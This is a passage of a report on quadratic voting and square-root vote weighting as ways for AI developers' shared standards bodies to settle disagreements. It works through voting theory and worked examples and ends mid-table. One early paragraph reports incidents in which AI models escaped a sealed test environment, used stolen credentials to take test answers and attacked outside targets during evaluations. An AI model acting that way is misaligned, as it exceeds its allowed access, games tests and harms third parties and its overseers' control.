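# Quadratic voting in shared governance bodies of AI developers, and where the square-root rule fails

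## Shared bodies of AI developers and how they vote

A shared body of AI developers is an organisation through which competing companies agree on common rules, mostly about safety. Some of these bodies have three or four members and some have more than a hundred. They all need a way to settle disagreements, and a few members have far more money and computing power than the rest. If votes are allocated by resources, those few can write the rules for everyone, but if every member has one vote, companies with little at risk can impose rules on the companies that build the most powerful models.

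Quadratic voting falls between giving each member one vote and weighting votes by size. Each member has a budget of credits, and casting v votes on an issue takes v² credits, so a member with a hundred times the credits of another can cast only ten times as many votes on it. The attraction for AI developers is that large companies would have more influence than small ones without the largest deciding alone. How far the rule achieves this depends on where the credits come from and who the members are.

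### What the members decide

Most plans for a shared body of AI developers begin with test standards. Members have to agree on which dangerous abilities to look for in a model before its release, which tests to run, and what result should hold the release back. The Frontier Model Forum, an association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published one shared standard of this kind, a framework for rating jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) by the risk they pose in cyberattacks.

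Incident reporting is a second task, and events in July 2026 made it urgent. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that two of its models had escaped a sealed-off test environment and used stolen credentials to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Ten days later, Anthropic reported that three of its models had attacked outside targets during evaluations that a configuration error had left connected to the internet. Both companies chose to publish these incidents, whereas a shared rule would set which incidents a developer must report, to whom and how soon.

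A body may also accredit auditors, deciding which outside firms are fit to check a developer's work. It may set capability limits by asking members to delay or withhold models above some level of ability. This last power would interfere most with the members' business.

Members have different interests in each of these decisions. Much of the cost of testing and auditing is the same for a small company as for a large one, so strict standards are a heavier burden on the small company. A limit on capability instead restricts the most advanced developer first. In *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026), the Chinese news agency 财联社 (Cailian Press) cites an OECD warning that high fixed costs and scarce computing power already make it hard for firms to enter the AI market. The article also cites analysts who think compliance costs could become another barrier for small laboratories.

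### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The most prominent plan for a new body began with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay of July 14, 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describe FINRA as a self-regulatory organisation that the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises.

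In the essay, the body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each, and updates them as models improve. A model that meets the thresholds is "Frontier-class", and its maker is a "Frontier Lab". At first, Frontier Labs voluntarily share their models up to 30 days before release for tests of abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks and making biological weapons. Once the tests prove reliable, a model must pass them to be sold in the US. Models below the thresholds are exempt. If the danger grows serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the Frontier Labs.

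Hassabis proposes that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, and that most of the money come from industry. He does not say how many seats the developers would hold or how the board would vote. This matters because the body sets the threshold that determines which developers count as Frontier Labs. If Frontier Labs have votes, moving the threshold also changes who can take part in later votes.

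The proposal quickly won backers, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division (Fortune, 2026). Hassabis told Axios that he hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a stronger body, a government agency that could, from its first day, block a model's release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his preference to the Federal Aviation Administration.

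According to Nguyen and colleagues, Bloomberg reported three days after the essay appeared that the White House was reviewing a proposal modeled on FINRA. The effort then stalled. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 (Li) for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that the industry should first agree on standards among its own members. The three companies had been meeting as a working group since July, according to 财联社, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the joint work on September 15.

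On September 24, the technology news site The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies planned to go ahead alone with a standards body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

The change removes a central part of the FINRA model: oversight by the SEC, which can reject FINRA's rules. With no agency above SAFA, a company that lost a vote would have no higher authority within the scheme to appeal to, and much more would depend on how SAFA allocates votes.

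SAFA's planned tasks are close to those in the essay. Its standards would be voluntary, as 财闻's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic拟成立AI安全标准机构，最快年底启动* (2026) notes. It would support third-party testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, set qualifications for auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, though some in the group doubt that it has the resources. The plans also give SAFA no defined enforcement power, as Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

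The group had made more progress on finding leaders than on designing the institution. According to 李, it had discussed several people for chief executive and chair, including Sriram Krishnan, an AI policy adviser in the Trump White House until June, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing organisation METR, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano were possible scientific advisers. The group had not yet approached all of these people.

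Membership was undecided too. Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to fall within the first round of assessments, but SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed the threshold. A company's models could thus become subject to standards it had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but thought the industry was divided over who drafts the rules, which companies take part in the drafting, and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

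A voting rule alone cannot resolve that complaint, because it distributes votes only among those the founders admit. As of early December 2026, there is no public account of how SAFA would fill its board, divide its votes or raise its budget.

### A broad alliance without the largest laboratories

The Open Secure AI Alliance takes the opposite approach. SiliconANGLE reports that it started on July 27, 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later. Its members include Nvidia, Cisco and Hugging Face, as well as companies that mainly use AI, such as Visa and the asset manager BlackRock. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August.

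The alliance's first proposal was a confidential channel for reporting security incidents involving AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Members would share details of incidents and near misses, and the alliance would look for failures that recur across members. Nvidia, Cisco, Hugging Face and two other companies led the drafting. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the text for open comment.

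With one vote each, any two of SAFA's three founders could overrule the third. In the 120-member alliance, a single member has less than one per cent of the votes, and it gets most of its influence by joining with others or by writing the draft that the rest discuss. The broad alliance is harder for one company to capture, but it can do little about the most capable models while the companies that build many of them stay outside.

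### Seats and votes in existing bodies

FINRA, the model for SAFA, groups brokerage firms by size to elect governors rather than giving each firm an equal say. Under the by-laws that came with its creation in 2007, firms with up to 150 staff registered to deal in securities together elect three governors, those with 151 to 499 elect one, and those with 500 or more elect three. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it.

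Firms in the same size class have equal votes, but some classes contain many more firms than others. If 3,000 small firms elect three governors and 150 large firms elect another three, there is one governor for every 1,000 small firms and one for every 50 large firms. A large firm's vote then carries twenty times the weight of a small firm's. FINRA therefore gives weight to size by assigning firms to classes according to their number of staff and giving each class a fixed number of seats.

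Bodies under the Linux Foundation usually tie seats to fees. In LF AI & Data, its umbrella organisation for AI projects, each company in the highest fee tier appoints one member of the governing board, and the companies that pay less jointly elect a few representatives. Each board member has one vote. A company can therefore secure a seat by paying the highest fee, but it cannot get more seats by paying more.

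The Frontier Model Forum's four founders promised a charter and an executive board when they announced it in July 2023, but they gave no formula for votes.

No shared body of AI developers is known to use quadratic voting, though one might, since private associations need not publish their voting rules. The case for using it among AI developers therefore rests on theory and on experience elsewhere.

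### Stake, compute and three ways to share votes

A member's stake is the resource that determines how many votes or credits it receives. In FINRA's elections the closest equivalent is the number of registered staff, and in a Linux Foundation body it is the fee. Many blockchain projects use tokens, which are digital units that holders can buy and sell. For AI developers an obvious candidate is compute, the processing capacity they use to train and run models. One can measure compute as a stock, by counting chips, or as a flow, by counting the arithmetic operations the chips perform over a given period.

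A small invented body will serve for calculations from here on. It has five members, and their stakes are their units of compute.

| Member | Compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 64 | 66.0% |
| B | 16 | 16.5% |
| C | 9 | 9.3% |
| D | 4 | 4.1% |
| E | 4 | 4.1% |
| Total | 97 | 100% |

Stake concentration is the degree to which a few members hold most of the stake. The simplest measure is the share of the largest member, here 66 per cent. Economists often use the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of all the shares, which takes account of every member:

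(64² + 16² + 9² + 4² + 4²) / 97² = 4,465 / 9,409 ≈ 0.47

The index would be 0.20 for five equal members and 1 for a single member with everything. Its reciprocal for the example body is about 2.1, so that body is about as concentrated as one with two equal members.

The simplest way to share votes is to give each member one. Any three of the five members then form a majority. C, D and E, who together hold 17 of the 97 units of compute, could therefore impose a costly standard on A and B, who hold the rest. Equal votes also make it worthwhile to set up extra members, since each gets a full vote whatever its size.

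Allocating votes in proportion to stake removes that problem but creates a worse one. A has 64 votes and the other four members have 33 between them, so A wins every decision that needs a simple majority. Raising the threshold to two thirds helps only a little. A then falls just short, with 66.0 per cent of the votes, but it needs the support of only one other member, and the other four can pass nothing without A.

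Quadratic voting narrows the gap in voting power between members. If credits are allocated in proportion to compute, A has sixteen times as many credits as D, but the most votes it can cast on one issue is four times D's maximum. Members can also save credits on issues they care little about and spend them on issues they care about more, which neither of the other two rules allows.

### A dispute over limits on capability

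A shared body of AI developers might vote on a proposal like the one Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI made on November 30, 2026. They proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web (2026) reported the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

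Setting a limit requires a measure, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next in a passage. A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and better predictors have lower perplexity.

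Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Such training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text, so a developer could stay within the limit while its models grew stronger.

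This disagreement is partly about how much risk to accept and partly about whether perplexity tracks ability at all. Developers' interests affect their positions on both questions. A would probably be the first to reach such a limit, while D and E might welcome the time to catch up. If the five-member body voted on the limit with equal votes, C, D and E could adopt it over A's objection. If votes were proportional to compute, A could reject the limit or accept it with a measure that its own training methods barely affect.

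## Quadratic voting as a price on votes

If the five members voted on that limit by quadratic voting, each would have to decide how much the outcome was worth to it and then choose how many votes to buy. Buying v votes costs v² credits in total, so each vote costs more than the last. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5 and the fourth 7. A member that already holds v votes pays 2v + 1 credits for one more. If members can buy fractions of a vote, the next small fraction costs 2v credits per vote.

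Members can buy votes for or against a proposal. Votes against count as negative, and the proposal passes if the total is above zero. Members pay for their votes whichever side wins. When the credits are real money, the organiser usually divides each member's payment equally among the other members as a refund. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that this refund does not affect how a member should vote, because the member's own votes do not change the refund it receives.

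### Why votes follow the strength of preference

Suppose that a proposal is worth u credits to a member: it would give up as many as u credits to turn certain defeat into certain adoption. For an opponent, u is negative. Let p be the pivotality of a vote, the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. If p is the same for every vote the member buys, then v votes raise the chance of adoption by pv, which is worth puv to the member. The votes cost v², so the member chooses v to make this difference as large as possible:

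puv − v²

One more vote brings a benefit of pu and costs about 2v. The member keeps buying as long as the benefit is larger than the cost, and stops when the two are equal:

pu = 2v, so v = pu / 2

A member that cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes. If all members have the same p, adding up their votes gives

total votes = (p / 2) × total of all values

The two totals always have the same sign, so the proposal passes exactly when the supporters would gain more from it than the opponents would lose. The statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl set out this central argument for the rule in their paper *Quadratic Voting* (2018). Members don't have to declare what the proposal is worth to them or know what it is worth to anyone else. Each member only needs to estimate how likely its votes are to change the result.

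For example, three developers, X, Y and Z, vote on a common testing rule worth +9 to X and −4 each to Y and Z, for a combined gain of 1. With one vote each, they reject it by two to one. Under quadratic voting with a pivotality of 0.2, X buys 0.9 votes, Y and Z buy 0.4 each, and the rule passes by 0.1 votes. X pays 0.81 credits for an expected benefit of 1.62, a net gain of 0.81. A full vote would have cost X 1 credit for an expected benefit of 1.80, a slightly smaller net gain of 0.80.

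Y and Z pay 0.16 credits each. If the organiser shares out the payments, each receives 0.485, and the net gain of 0.325 is small compensation for a loss of 4. The rule is efficient in the economic sense, since it picks the option with the larger total value, but it may still leave the losing side much worse off.

The result also depends on all three agreeing on p. If Y and Z thought the vote was closer than X did, and put p at 0.25, they would buy 0.5 votes each and defeat the proposal. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2018), a companion paper by Lalley and Weyl, shows that pivotality is not exactly equal even when all voters calculate correctly, though it is nearly equal for most voters in a large group. Laboratory experiments give the argument some support. Lalley and Weyl report that participants' votes were generally proportional to their values, with some noise, though they did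 not precisely match the theory's predictions.

### Why the price has to be a square

The same calculation works for other prices. If v votes cost v to the power k, with k greater than 1, one more vote costs about k times v to the power k − 1. Setting this equal to pu gives

v = (pu / k)^(1/(k−1))

Votes now rise with u to the power 1/(k − 1), which equals 1 only when k is 2. The table shows what happens at other prices, first for the testing rule and then for a rule worth only +7 to X. The three developers should adopt the first rule, which has a total value of +1, and reject the second, which has a total of −1. Each cell compares X's votes with those of Y and Z together, leaving out a constant that is the same for all three.

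| Cost of v votes | Votes rise with | Values +9, −4, −4 | Values +7, −4, −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v^1.5 | u² | 81 to 32, adopted | 49 to 32, adopted |
| v² | u | 9 to 8, adopted | 7 to 8, rejected |
| v³ | √u | 3 to 4, rejected | 2.6 to 4, rejected |
| v^k, k very large | one vote each | 1 to 2, rejected | 1 to 2, rejected |

Only the square leads to the right result in both decisions. A lower power makes extra votes too cheap for the member that cares most. As k falls towards 1, the exponent on u grows without limit, and the member with the strongest preference eventually outvotes all the others together. A higher power makes extra votes so expensive that members with strong and weak preferences cast almost the same number of votes, which is close to majority rule.

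Lalley and Weyl prove the point for a much wider class of prices than powers of v. They call a price robustly optimal if the vote total has the same sign as the total of the values for any number of voters, any set of values and any shared pivotality above zero. They show that a price is robustly optimal if and only if it is quadratic. This is because votes are proportional to values only if the cost of the next vote is proportional to the votes already held, and only a quadratic price rises this way. Multiplying the price by a constant doesn't change the outcome, since at 5v² credits for v votes, for example, everyone buys a fifth as many votes.

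The theorem assumes that a group should choose the option with the highest total value. Eguia and Xefteris, in *Implementation by vote-buying mechanisms*, treat this as one aim among many. They find that in large groups, when the first votes are cheap and each additional vote costs more than the last, the outcome depends only on how steeply the cost rises for very small numbers of votes. Each steepness corresponds to a different balance between how many people support an option and how much they would pay for it.

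In one of their examples, a quarter of the population supports a proposal and three quarters oppose it, but each supporter is willing to pay ten times as much as each opponent. The supporters win as long as the power k is below about 3.1. A body that wanted the number of members on each side to count for more could therefore choose a higher power than the square without being inconsistent. It would give up some total value for wider agreement.

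### Money, equal credits and credits set by stake

In the derivation, members limit how many votes they buy because they value their credits. Why they value them depends on where the credits come from.

When members buy votes with real money, they give up whatever else the money could buy. There is no cap on how many votes they can buy, and a body can hold a single ballot without planning any others. *Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends this version to choices among several options. Members buy votes for or against each option and, for each one, pay the rest of the group the square of the number of votes. For example, 4 votes for one option, 3 against another and 1 for a third would cost 16 + 9 + 1 = 26. Money makes members' values comparable, but it measures willingness to pay, which rises with wealth. Eguia and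 Xefteris calculate that, under plausible assumptions, a US household at the 80th percentile of income would have about five times the influence of one at the 20th percentile that cared equally about the outcome.

Giving everyone the same number of artificial credits removes that advantage. Voters divide this fixed budget among several referendums. Georgescu and colleagues trace this version to *Quadratic Election Law* (2016), in which the law professors Eric Posner and Nicholas Stephanopoulos looked for a form of quadratic voting that could fit American election law. Eguia and Xefteris report that in May 2019 the Democratic majority in Colorado's House of Representatives used a quadratic price to choose among proposals for more than $40 million of discretionary spending.

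Artificial credits have no use outside the voting, so members save them only to spend on other issues. If there is just one issue, everyone spends the whole budget on it and all have equal votes again. With several issues, each member divides its budget according to its own priorities. Suppose a member has 100 credits for two issues, which are worth 3 and 4 to it, and votes are equally likely to matter on both. It does best by casting 6 votes on the first issue and 8 on the second, using 36 + 64 = 100 credits. A member to which the same issues are worth 30 and 40 casts the same votes. Votes cast with equal credits therefore show which issues matter most to each member, but not which members have most at stake overall. Among AI developers, a company whose whole business depended on the outcomes could have no more influence than one for which they were a minor concern.

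Lalley and Weyl deal with this by assuming that there are many small issues, so that a saved credit keeps a steady value, and that credits are distributed in a way the group considers fair, such as equally. Under the second assumption, total value in credits is by definition the right measure of what is best for the group.

Credits set by stake look similar but make that assumption much less plausible. If the example body gave each member one credit for every unit of compute, voting would not use up any chips, and the body could issue new credits every year. As with equal credits, members who voted on one issue would give up only votes on other issues. Suppose that A, with 64 credits, and D, with 4, both value one issue at 3 and another at 4. A then casts 4.8 votes on the first and 6.4 on the second, while D casts 1.2 and 1.6. A casts four times as many votes as D on each issue, although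 it cares no more about either.

The vote total still reflects value measured in credits, but credits are scarcer for D than for A, so the same concern counts for less when D holds it. The efficiency argument can justify the outcome only if the members already agree, for some other reason, that A should have sixteen times as many credits as D.

### From taxes on public goods to a price on votes

Quadratic voting grew out of a problem in public finance. People have a reason to understate how much they want a park or a dam if they expect to be charged according to what they say, and a reason to exaggerate if others will pay. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the attempts to solve this problem back to William Vickrey's 1961 work on auctions. They see the same principle behind all of these attempts, that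 each person should pay the cost their choice imposes on everyone else.

Edward Clarke applied the principle to collective decisions in 1971, and Theodore Groves developed a more general family of such schemes. Under Clarke's version, voters state what each option is worth to them, and the option with the higher total wins. A voter whose participation changes the result pays the net loss this causes the others. In the testing rule example, X's participation changes the result from rejection to adoption and leaves Y and Z worse off by a combined 8 credits, so X pays 8 and the others pay nothing. Each voter acting alone does best by stating their true values, whatever the others do.

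Two voters acting together can easily defeat the scheme. If Y and Z claim that the rule would cost them 10 each, it fails by 20 to 9. With either one absent, it would still fail by 10 to 9, so neither changes the result and neither pays anything. Lalley and Weyl give this weakness as one reason the scheme is impractical. Another is that the payments can be large and hard to predict.

Groves and the economist John Ledyard introduced a quadratic charge in 1977. As described in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods* (Groves and Ledyard, 1980), each person requests an amount of a public good, possibly negative, and the government provides the sum. Everyone pays a fixed share of the cost plus a charge that rises with the square of the distance between their own request and the average of the others'. If the others ask for 10 units on average, someone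 who asks for 14 is charged sixteen times as much as someone who asks for 11. The charge falls when the others disagree more among themselves. People with unusual tastes can do badly. For example, someone with no interest in the good could owe more than he owns if his neighbours want a great deal of it.

Around 1980, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser replaced money with points. In earlier point systems, influence rose in proportion to points, so voters nearly always did best by putting all their points on a single issue. In the Hylland–Zeckhauser scheme, as Tideman and Plassmann explain, influence rises with the square root of the points. The government proposes an amount of each public good, and every citizen has the same number of points to spend on moving the amounts up or down. Spending 25 points on an amount moves it by 5 units. The government revises its proposal and repeats the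 process until the upward and downward moves cancel out. Hylland and Zeckhauser also gave an early form of the argument that only a quadratic price works.

Both of these schemes set quantities. Lalley and Weyl regard that as a serious limitation because groups of voters rarely choose quantities directly. A body of AI developers might do so quite often. For example, members could spend credits to raise or lower a benchmark threshold or a limit on perplexity. Accrediting an auditor, however, is a yes-or-no decision.

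Weyl proposed the quadratic price for yes-or-no decisions in 2012. Jacob Goeree and Jingjing Zhang independently developed a similar rule, but to set their price the organiser must know the number of voters and how widely their values vary, which Weyl's version doesn't require. Weyl and Lalley supplied the proofs, and Weyl worked with Posner on how companies and governments might use the rule.

### Posner and Weyl's plan for company votes

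The closest precedent for a body of AI developers is a plan for shareholders. In most companies each share carries one vote, so whoever controls a majority of the shares can push through a merger that benefits the majority at the expense of everyone else. Posner and Weyl's law review article *Quadratic Voting as Efficient Corporate Governance* proposes that shares carry no votes. Instead, anyone with an interest in the outcome of a decision could buy votes for that decision, paying in dollars the square of the number bought.

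The money would go to the company and ultimately to its shareholders, which would make votes cheaper for the largest of them. A shareholder with 40 per cent of the company would in effect get back $40 of every $100 it spent on votes. Posner and Weyl would therefore refund anyone with more than 1 per cent of the shares only 1 per cent of what it paid for its own votes, and give the rest to the other shareholders. The 40 per cent owner would then bear $99 of every $100. A body that returned voting payments to AI developers in proportion to their compute would need a similar limit, or A would recover 66 per cent of what it spent.

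The plan also requires confidential voting and makes collusion and side payments illegal, with enforcement under antitrust law. The ban is needed because the same number of votes costs less when shareholders split them. One shareholder pays $100 for ten votes, but two who agree to cast five each pay $50 in total. Secrecy helps with enforcement because paying for someone else's votes is risky when the buyer can't see how that person voted.

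Neither safeguard would carry over easily to AI developers. In a body with three members, like the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, a member that knows the vote total can subtract its own votes to find the other two members' net vote. If it knows one partner's position, it can work out the other's. A ban on collusion is also awkward for an organisation whose members meet to agree on rules. They would have to settle the text of a standard together and then decide separately how many votes to cast on it.

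Allowing outsiders to buy votes would be an even larger change. Posner and Weyl's plan is open to everyone with an interest, not only to shareholders. In a standards body, the same principle would let companies such as Cohere vote on rules that might later bind them, without waiting for the founders to admit them. It would also let a chip maker or a foreign competitor vote.

In *Quadratic Vote Buying, Square Root Voting, and Corporate Governance*, published on a Harvard Law School website, Posner and Weyl (2013) suggest a simpler version in which each shareholder gets votes equal to the square root of the number of shares they hold. The company then has no payments to collect or return. Anyone who wants more votes has to buy more shares, and v votes require v² shares.

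The post's example is an investor who expects to gain $1,000 from a merger and believes that each vote raises the chance of approval by 0.01, so each vote is worth $10 to her. Holding a share costs her $1, because she would rather use the money elsewhere. She stops buying at v = 5 votes, where 10 = 2v. The post concludes that she buys five shares, but by its own rule five votes take 25 shares. It also describes the $1,000 as a gain per share but treats it as a fixed sum, although her total gain would then grow with every share she bought.

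The literature that proposes these two plans reports no use of either. Five years later, Lalley and Weyl still called corporate uses of quadratic voting "far more speculative" than its use in opinion surveys, and advised against them until more small-scale experiments had been done. The square-root version also removes the price of votes for people who already own shares. An investor who has held 25 shares for years has five votes on every motion and gives up nothing to cast them, whether or not she cares about the outcome.

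## Three square-root rules, and why fewer votes need not mean less power

Posner and Weyl gave their two company plans different names, but writers on blockchain projects often call both quadratic voting. An older rule for weighting the votes of states in a federation adds to the confusion because it also contains a square root. Each of the three rules has its own justification, so an argument for one may not apply to another.

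Members buy votes under quadratic pricing but receive them according to their stake under square-root weighting. Penrose's law applies to a council in which each delegate votes on behalf of a state. It gives each delegate votes in proportion to the square root of the state's population, so that citizens of large and small states have the same influence on the council.

| Rule | Number of votes | What the voter gives up |
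|---|---|---|
| Quadratic pricing | Square root of the credits spent on the issue | Credits for other issues, or money |
| Square-root weighting | Square root of the whole stake, on every issue | Nothing |
| Penrose's law | Proportional to the square root of the state's population | Nothing |

Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, treat spending V² credits to buy V votes as equivalent to committing w tokens to get √w votes. The two are equivalent if the holder commits everything to a single proposal. In the blockchain projects they study, however, voting uses up no tokens, so the same balance counts in full on the next proposal. Lalley and Weyl's proof depends on votes having a price, so it does not cover a rule under which votes are free.

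Kovalchuk, Rodinko and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Decentralization in Blockchain Decision-Making Through Quadratic Voting and Its Generalization*, distinguish three rules that are all called quadratic voting. Suppose A, the largest member of the example body, has 64 credits and gives two issues equal weight. If it divides the credits first and then takes square roots, it has √32, or about 5.7 votes, on each issue. If it takes the square root first and then divides, it has 4 votes on each. If it can use the square root of all its credits every time, it has 8 on each. Dividing first is quadratic pricing, and using all the credits every time is square-root weighting. The rules are easy to mix up, and the two that involve division are numbered in opposite orders in the paper's abstract and its formal definitions.

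### How a budget of stake turns into votes

A formula in *Quadratic Voting in Blockchain Governance* by Dimitri (2022) connects pricing with weighting. A member has a stake of s credits for a session with several issues, and issue r is worth v_r to it. In one version of the model, every vote on any issue adds the same amount to the member's chance of winning. The member then does best by casting votes in proportion to value, as in Lalley and Weyl's argument, and the budget sets the scale:

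votes on issue r = √s × v_r / √(v_1² + v_2² + …)

The fraction measures how important the issue is to the member compared with the rest of the agenda. For the member with 100 credits and issues worth 3 and 4, the fractions are 3/5 and 4/5, which gives the 6 and 8 votes calculated earlier.

With only one issue, the fraction is 1 whatever the issue is worth, and the member casts √s votes. A standards body that issued fresh credits for each decision would therefore be using square-root weighting. To learn how strongly members feel, it would have to use one budget for several decisions, such as a year's test thresholds and auditor approvals.

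Dimitri also examines a version in which the chance of winning equals the member's share of all the votes cast on the issue. This treats everyone else's votes as hostile, which he admits is a simplification. If all members have the same stake and the same values, each divides its credits, rather than its votes, in proportion to value:

votes on issue r = √(s × v_r / total value of all issues)

The member with 100 credits now spends about 43 on one issue and 57 on the other, casting 6.5 and 7.6 votes. An issue that is four times as valuable gets only twice as many votes. Stronger preferences still get more votes, but not in proportion, and the vote total may no longer have the same sign as the total value. With one issue, this formula also reduces to √s.

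An example from the same paper shows what smaller members gain when votes use up credits. X has 10 credits, Y has 4, and they vote on two issues. X cares more about the first and casts 3 votes on it and 1 on the second, which uses 9 + 1 credits. Y cares only about the second, casts 2 votes there and wins it because X had to divide its credits. Under square-root weighting alone, X would have about 3.2 votes on each issue against Y's 2, and would win both.

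### Penrose's law and its independent citizens

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, published his square-root law in 1946, when the voting system of the new United Nations was under discussion. It addresses the problem that a delegate must vote yes or no for a whole state and cannot represent the minority at home. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, 2011) illustrates this with an imaginary case in which Italians favour a proposal by 30 million to 29 million and all 43 million Spaniards oppose it. If each delegate's votes are proportional to population, Italy outvotes Spain by 59 to 43, although 72 million people in the two countries oppose the proposal and only 30 million favour it.

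Penrose's derivation starts with one citizen in a state of N people, where N is odd. The citizen's vote decides the state's position only if the other N − 1 citizens split evenly. Suppose that each of them votes yes or no independently, with equal probability, as if by tossing a coin. If N − 1 = 2j, the probability of an even split is

(2j)! / (j!)² × (1/2)^(2j) ≈ 1/√(πj) ≈ √(2/(πN))

The first approximation uses Stirling's formula for large factorials. In a state of 101 people, a citizen's vote is decisive about 8 per cent of the time, and in a state of 10,001, about 0.8 per cent. When the population grows a hundredfold, each person's influence falls to a tenth.

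A citizen affects the council's decision only when the citizen's vote is decisive in the state and the state's vote is decisive in the council, so the citizen's influence is the product of these two probabilities. In a state with N citizens, the first probability is proportional to 1/√N. If the state's power in the council is proportional to √N, the √N factors cancel and citizens of every state have the same influence.

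Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, reach the same weights by another route. They choose each state's number of votes so that the council's result is, on average, as close as possible to a popular vote of the whole federation. If opinion in one state is independent of opinion in the others, the best number of votes for a state is its expected margin, the average surplus of the winning side in that state. Voters on the losing side cancel out an equal number of winners, so the delegate represents only the surplus. If citizens also vote independently of one another, the expected margin among N of them is about 0.8√N. A million people voting by coin toss would produce an average margin of about 800.

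Both routes assume that citizens decide independently. In a model by Kirsch and Langner, a shared influence, such as a tradition or a group of opinion makers, raises or lowers everyone's chance of voting yes. The expected margin then grows in proportion to N, and so do the best weights. Grimmett (2018), in *On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems*, calculates the probability that a citizen is decisive in such cases. It is 1/N if the shared chance of voting yes is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and it shrinks exponentially as the population grows if that chance is always either one third or two thirds.

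Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that real voters influence one another but still defend the square-root law for the European Union. Correlations between voters differ from issue to issue and change over time, so a rival system would be hard to base on them. Grimmett calls the law's assumptions fragile but offers no better weights.

That defence may work for states, but it does not help a company. A developer's management settles on one position without a staff vote, so all 64 units of A's compute stand behind the same vote, as if A were a state whose citizens always agree. The margin is then the whole population, and the law's own reasoning no longer gives a square root. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (Petróczy, 2025) reports Beisbart and Bovens's finding that, when interests are perfectly correlated, votes should be proportional to size if the aim is the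 greatest total benefit, and equal if the aim is to give everyone the same expected benefit. AI developers can adopt square roots as a compromise between those two positions, but they can't cite Penrose's law in support.

### Power in the example body

Penrose's way of measuring influence does apply to companies. The American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965, and it usually carries his name. To calculate a member's Banzhaf index, one lists every way in which the other members could divide into yes and no, and counts the divisions in which the member's own vote would settle the result. The member is critical in those divisions. With n members, the others can divide in 2^(n−1) ways, so

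absolute index = critical divisions / 2^(n−1)

normalised index = critical divisions / total for all members

The absolute index is the probability that a voter is decisive if all the others vote by coin toss. The normalised index turns these probabilities into shares that add up to 100 per cent.

The figures for the five-member body from here on are this report's own calculations. Under square-root weighting, the members have 8, 4, 3, 2 and 2 votes, 19 in all, and a proposal needs 10. A has 8 votes and every other member has at least 2, so A wins with any one partner and loses only if the other four all vote against it, by 11 to 8.

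The other four can divide in 16 ways. A is critical in 14 of them, all except the two in which the four agree. B is critical only when A is on one side and C, D and E are all on the other, which happens in two ways, with A voting yes or A voting no. The same reasoning gives C, D and E two critical divisions each, so the total for all five is 22.

| Member | Share of compute | Votes | Share of votes | Critical divisions | Share of power |
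|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 66.0% | 8 | 42.1% | 14 | 63.6% |
| B | 16.5% | 4 | 21.1% | 2 | 9.1% |
| C | 9.3% | 3 | 15.8% | 2 | 9.1% |
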